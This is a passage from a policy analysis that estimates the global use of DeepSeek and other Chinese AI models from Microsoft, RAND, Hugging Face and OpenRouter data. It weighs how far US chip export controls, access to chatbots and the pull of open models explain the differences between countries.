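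These shares cover people who visit DeepSeek's own service. Someone who uses Yotta's chatbot in India or Sunbird's Sunflower in Uganda is also using a Chinese open model, but Microsoft would not count them as a DeepSeek user. Downloads and developer traffic capture more of that use but give little information about where it happens.

### How Microsoft counts users

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates the number of AI users in each country. Microsoft counts how many people visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and its own Copilot, on Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. It then adjusts for how many people in the country have a computer and how much of the country's internet traffic comes from phones.

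Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users visit AI services and the adjustment for computer ownership is 0.3. Then 9% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the country's phone traffic is twice its computer traffic, the method assumes that 18% use AI on a phone. Some people do both, and multiplying the two shares gives an overlap of 1.6%. The final estimate is 9 + 18 − 1.6 = 25.4%.

Most of the users in this example are on phones, and Microsoft estimated their number from the behaviour of people with computers. This is a serious weakness in Africa, where many people go online only by phone. Windows data would also miss most people who use DeepSeek because it came installed on their Huawei phone.

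The data are thinnest in the countries that matter most here. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. They estimated AI use separately for Zimbabwe but had too little data to do so for Ethiopia, Uganda and Niger, so they gave each of those three its region's average. This implies that 66% of Uganda's internet users use AI, a higher rate than in Singapore, which is hard to believe. The paper covers all AI use, but DeepSeek's shares presumably come from the same records, so its shares in Ethiopia and Uganda may be based on few computers.

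Microsoft also has a commercial interest. It sells a rival chatbot and cloud services, and it opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would help China. A report that China is gaining ground in Africa supports Microsoft's case for looser export rules and more government help. Juan Lavista Ferres, who runs the lab that produced the figures, told the Associated Press that the lab looks beyond the company's business in its work. Microsoft's interest is a good reason to compare the estimates with data from other sources, but it doesn't make them wrong.

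### Large shares of small markets

At the end of 2025, Microsoft estimated that 8.4% of working-age people in Belarus used AI. If DeepSeek's 56% market share means its share of those users, then 4.7% of working-age Belarusians used it, or roughly 280,000 out of about 6 million.

The proportions are smaller in Africa. DeepSeek reached an estimated 0.7% to 1% of working-age people in Ethiopia, based on a regional estimate that 6.8% used AI. Because 28.3% of working-age Americans used AI, DeepSeek would have needed 3% of the American market to reach the same proportion of people there. A market share four times as large in Africa can therefore mean the same number of users per head.

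Microsoft has updated its figures for overall AI use twice since then. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, including 15.4% in the Global South. AI use had grown by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia since June 2025, compared with about 18% worldwide. DeepSeek may have contributed to that growth, but the update doesn't include new market shares.

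By the second quarter of 2026, the AI adoption rate among working-age people had reached 18.8% worldwide, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The rate in the Global South was 16.2%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Neither account gives a new share for DeepSeek, so the country estimates of its share are about a year old.

### Visits to chatbot websites

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, provides an independent check. It compares seven American AI services with thirteen Chinese ones, using estimates of website traffic from 135 countries between April 2024 and August 2025.

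The Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By August, American services had about 93%, so the Chinese share had fallen to roughly 7%. Chinese services did best in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China, which broadly matches Microsoft's map. They passed 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11.

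The surge in use of Chinese models was far too widespread for the 2025 caps to explain it, although the timing would fit the exclusion view. The Chinese share rose while the caps were pending and was lower after Washington dropped them. DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), and it reached the top of Apple's free chart in the United States. Traffic to American services also kept growing, so many people were probably trying DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT. R1 gave them a free reasoning model while OpenAI reserved its best ones for subscribers.

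Wang and Siler-Evans found that price, language and diplomacy each explained little of the differences between countries. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions. Chinese developers had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported. China announced more AI cooperation with foreign governments than the United States did, but they doubted that diplomacy affects which chatbot people use.

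ChatGPT is free too, which is a problem for the simplest version of the view that price and access explain the use of Chinese models. Access remains a plausible explanation, because ChatGPT may be blocked or DeepSeek may already be on a user's phone. Price should matter more to developers who pay by the token, but website traffic does not include them, nor does it include phone apps or models that people run on their own computers. Leaving out models run on people's own computers probably understates Chinese use, because most of the leading American models cannot be downloaded.

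### Downloads and adapted models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025.

A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches it once to serve a million customers adds one. This way of counting raises the figures for small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 had as many downloads as all the tracked models of six other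 developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

Adapted models are better evidence of real use, because somebody has to choose a model and retrain it. Lambert and Brand counted new adaptations with more than five downloads and found that 70% were based on Chinese models in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

Chinese models lead in every count of downloads, but the size of the lead depends on what is included. In the year to March 2026, they received 62% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Hugging Face (2026) gives 41% over a similar period for its whole platform, which includes many models besides prominent language models. Alibaba counts over 3 billion downloads of Qwen. Fortune (2026) reports that this took six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade body, describes it as a cumulative total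 across several websites. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

These figures group models by the location of the developer's headquarters and don't show where the users are, so a download of Qwen in Ohio counts the same as one in Jakarta. The 70% figure therefore cannot show whether restricted countries turned to Chinese models more than other countries did.

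Qwen began to gain ground among people adapting models after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before the AI Diffusion Rule. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a much larger lead in use, because people choosing among free models tend to take the best one.

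American developers have done well when they published strong open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as any other model of similar size. Lambert and Brand compared new models with the tenth most downloaded model in the same size group at the same age. After six months, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below it. In Africa too, openness seems to matter more than nationality. An interviewee in the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* named Meta's Llama alongside Chinese models as an option for African users, who were also using small models developed in Africa.

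### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its token counts measure how much work the models do. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand.

That figure leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT. When OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz included them, Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of use and closed models for about 70%, according to *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025). Those shares leave almost nothing for American and European open models, so the 30% may have been a peak.

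Chinese models appeared to do even better in February 2026. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's count of 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models on OpenRouter, compared with 2.7 trillion for American ones. The count seems to cover only the most popular models.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they are developers who compare prices and can change models easily. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. A program that writes code all day can use as many tokens as thousands of people chatting. Chinese models can therefore have a large share of OpenRouter's traffic but only 7% of visits to chatbot websites. The difference fits the price-and-access view, because developers see prices that chatbot users do not.

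### The United States and its allies

Few people in allied countries use DeepSeek's own service. Microsoft attributes this to established alternatives, and found minimal use in Israel and South Korea. Politics is another reason. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit DeepSeek because of security concerns, and in 2025 Microsoft banned its employees from using it, according to the Associated Press.

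Yet in June 2026 Microsoft was reportedly considering an adapted version of DeepSeek V4 for Copilot Cowork, its AI tool for businesses. Liang (2026) reports in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* that Microsoft wanted a cheaper alternative to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft could run the model on its own servers without sending data to China, so the plan would be consistent with the ban on DeepSeek's app. Customers would use a Chinese model under an American brand, and most of them would not appear in any estimate of DeepSeek's market share.

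Microsoft does not need an export licence to install Nvidia chips in the United States. Its interest in DeepSeek, like that of the American companies Nolan describes, shows that cost alone can attract a buyer with excellent access to chips. A company in São Paulo may choose a Chinese model for the same reason. There does not seem to be a reliable figure for how many American companies run Chinese models, so it is impossible to say whether Brazilian companies do so more often.

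### DeepSeek's share and the chip rules

The table compares DeepSeek's share with each country's access to American chips and chatbots in late 2025. The chip column uses the country groups in BIS's regulations. The last column is DeepSeek's share multiplied by Microsoft's estimate of overall AI use.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | American AI chips | American chatbots | DeepSeek users, % of working-age people |
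|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | Licence, normally refused | Restricted | 14.5 |
| Belarus | 56% | Licence, normally refused | Restricted | 4.7 |
| Cuba | 49% | Licence, normally refused | Restricted | 3.0 |
| Russia | 43% | Licence, normally refused | Restricted | 3.4 |
| Iran | about 25% | Licence, normally refused | Restricted | 2.7 |
| Syria | about 23% | Licence, normally refused | Long restricted | 1.6 |
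| Zimbabwe | 11–14% | Licence, normally refused | Available | 0.8–1.1 |
| Ethiopia | 11–14% | Unclear | Available | 0.7–1.0 |
| Uganda | 11–14% | No licence needed | Available | 0.7–1.0 |
| Niger | 11–14% | No licence needed | Available | 1.0–1.3 |

Zimbabwe is the most useful case because its access to American chips is formally as limited as Russia's. BIS places it in group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. Uganda and Niger are in none of the groups that the 2023 chip rules cover. Ethiopia's status is less clear. The State Department restricted arms exports to it in 2021, and BIS bases D:5 on the State Department's list, but published versions of D:5 have not always included Ethiopia.

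DeepSeek's share falls in the same narrow range in Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. If chip restrictions drove people to DeepSeek, its share should be higher in Zimbabwe than in the other two, and Zimbabwe's close ties with China should raise it further. The shares could still differ within that range, with Zimbabwe at 14% and Uganda at 11%, but that gap would be small compared with the gap between Zimbabwe and Russia.

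The countries with much higher shares are those where both American chatbots and American chips are restricted. A Russian who cannot easily open ChatGPT has an obvious reason to use DeepSeek, whether or not Russian data centres can buy Nvidia chips. The chatbot restrictions come mostly from sanctions and company policies, although China also blocks many foreign services itself. Citing the figures for Belarus and Cuba as evidence about chip exports confuses the limits on chips with the restrictions on chatbots.

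Africa's higher overall use points the same way, since most African countries have never needed a licence for American chips.

However, the comparison is a weak test of whether a shortage of chips makes countries turn to China, because people can use chatbots without chips in their own country. The United Arab Emirates had the world's highest rate of AI use in 2025, when exporters needed licences to send advanced chips there. In poor countries, getting online is a bigger obstacle. Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 countries with the least internet access, among those with good enough data, 23% of people who were online used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere.

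A chip shortage should instead affect companies that run models locally, which Microsoft's figures do not cover. The comparison is a better test of whether resentment pushes people toward Chinese AI, because an angry public could switch chatbots quickly, but few Ugandans or Zimbabweans are likely to have heard of American export tiers.

Microsoft also gives only one set of market shares, so readers cannot see how they changed after a restriction. Regular updates would allow a better test of the November 2026 rule. If DeepSeek's share rose more in Thailand and Indonesia than in the Philippines, where buyers still need no licence, that would give some support to the exclusion view. Downloads by country would be even better evidence because they would include companies running models on local chips.

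### From a Chinese model to Chinese hardware

American analysts worry that Chinese models will help sell Chinese infrastructure. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission, argues that China's open-model strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), Daniels and Dohmen warn that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology and infrastructure, and recommend that Washington support American open models and adjust its export controls.

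Chinese open models could plausibly draw customers to Chinese cloud services, since Huawei already sells DeepSeek to African start-ups together with its own storage. But a start-up could get the same model from an American or European host. Huawei doesn't appear to publish how many customers came for DeepSeek, or how many of them stayed to buy something else.

There is less evidence of a link to chips. Sunbird adapted Qwen on Nvidia H200s, and Yotta ran DeepSeek on Nvidia H100s. Most downloaded models are small enough to run without a data centre. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming card. Someone who downloads it has no more reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips than before.

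Malaysia's abandoned plan of May 2025 combined Ascend chips with a DeepSeek model, and the projects in Brazil and Egypt pair Huawei with iFlytek. In each case the supplier or government put the hardware and software together from the start. None of the published accounts describes officials who began with a free Chinese model and later bought Chinese chips because of it.

Chinese hardware can also increase the use of Chinese models. Huawei's phones and its links with telecoms companies help spread DeepSeek. A survey might therefore find that countries with more Chinese hardware also use more Chinese models, even if the models had not led anyone to buy the hardware.

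Developers also switch models too quickly for a model's hardware partner to rely on their business. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, while a model released in December by the Chinese company Xiaomi reached 27.2%. A data-centre owner who bought chips to suit DeepSeek's models in June would have had to run other models by January to keep many of those developers as customers.

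The link between Chinese models and Chinese hardware could become stronger for the largest models, which need many chips. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters, and it has worked with Huawei to make its models run on Ascend chips. If a future version ran much better on Ascend chips than on Nvidia's, a company building a data centre around DeepSeek would have a reason to buy from Huawei. The company would still have to find enough Ascend chips for sale and risk American penalties.
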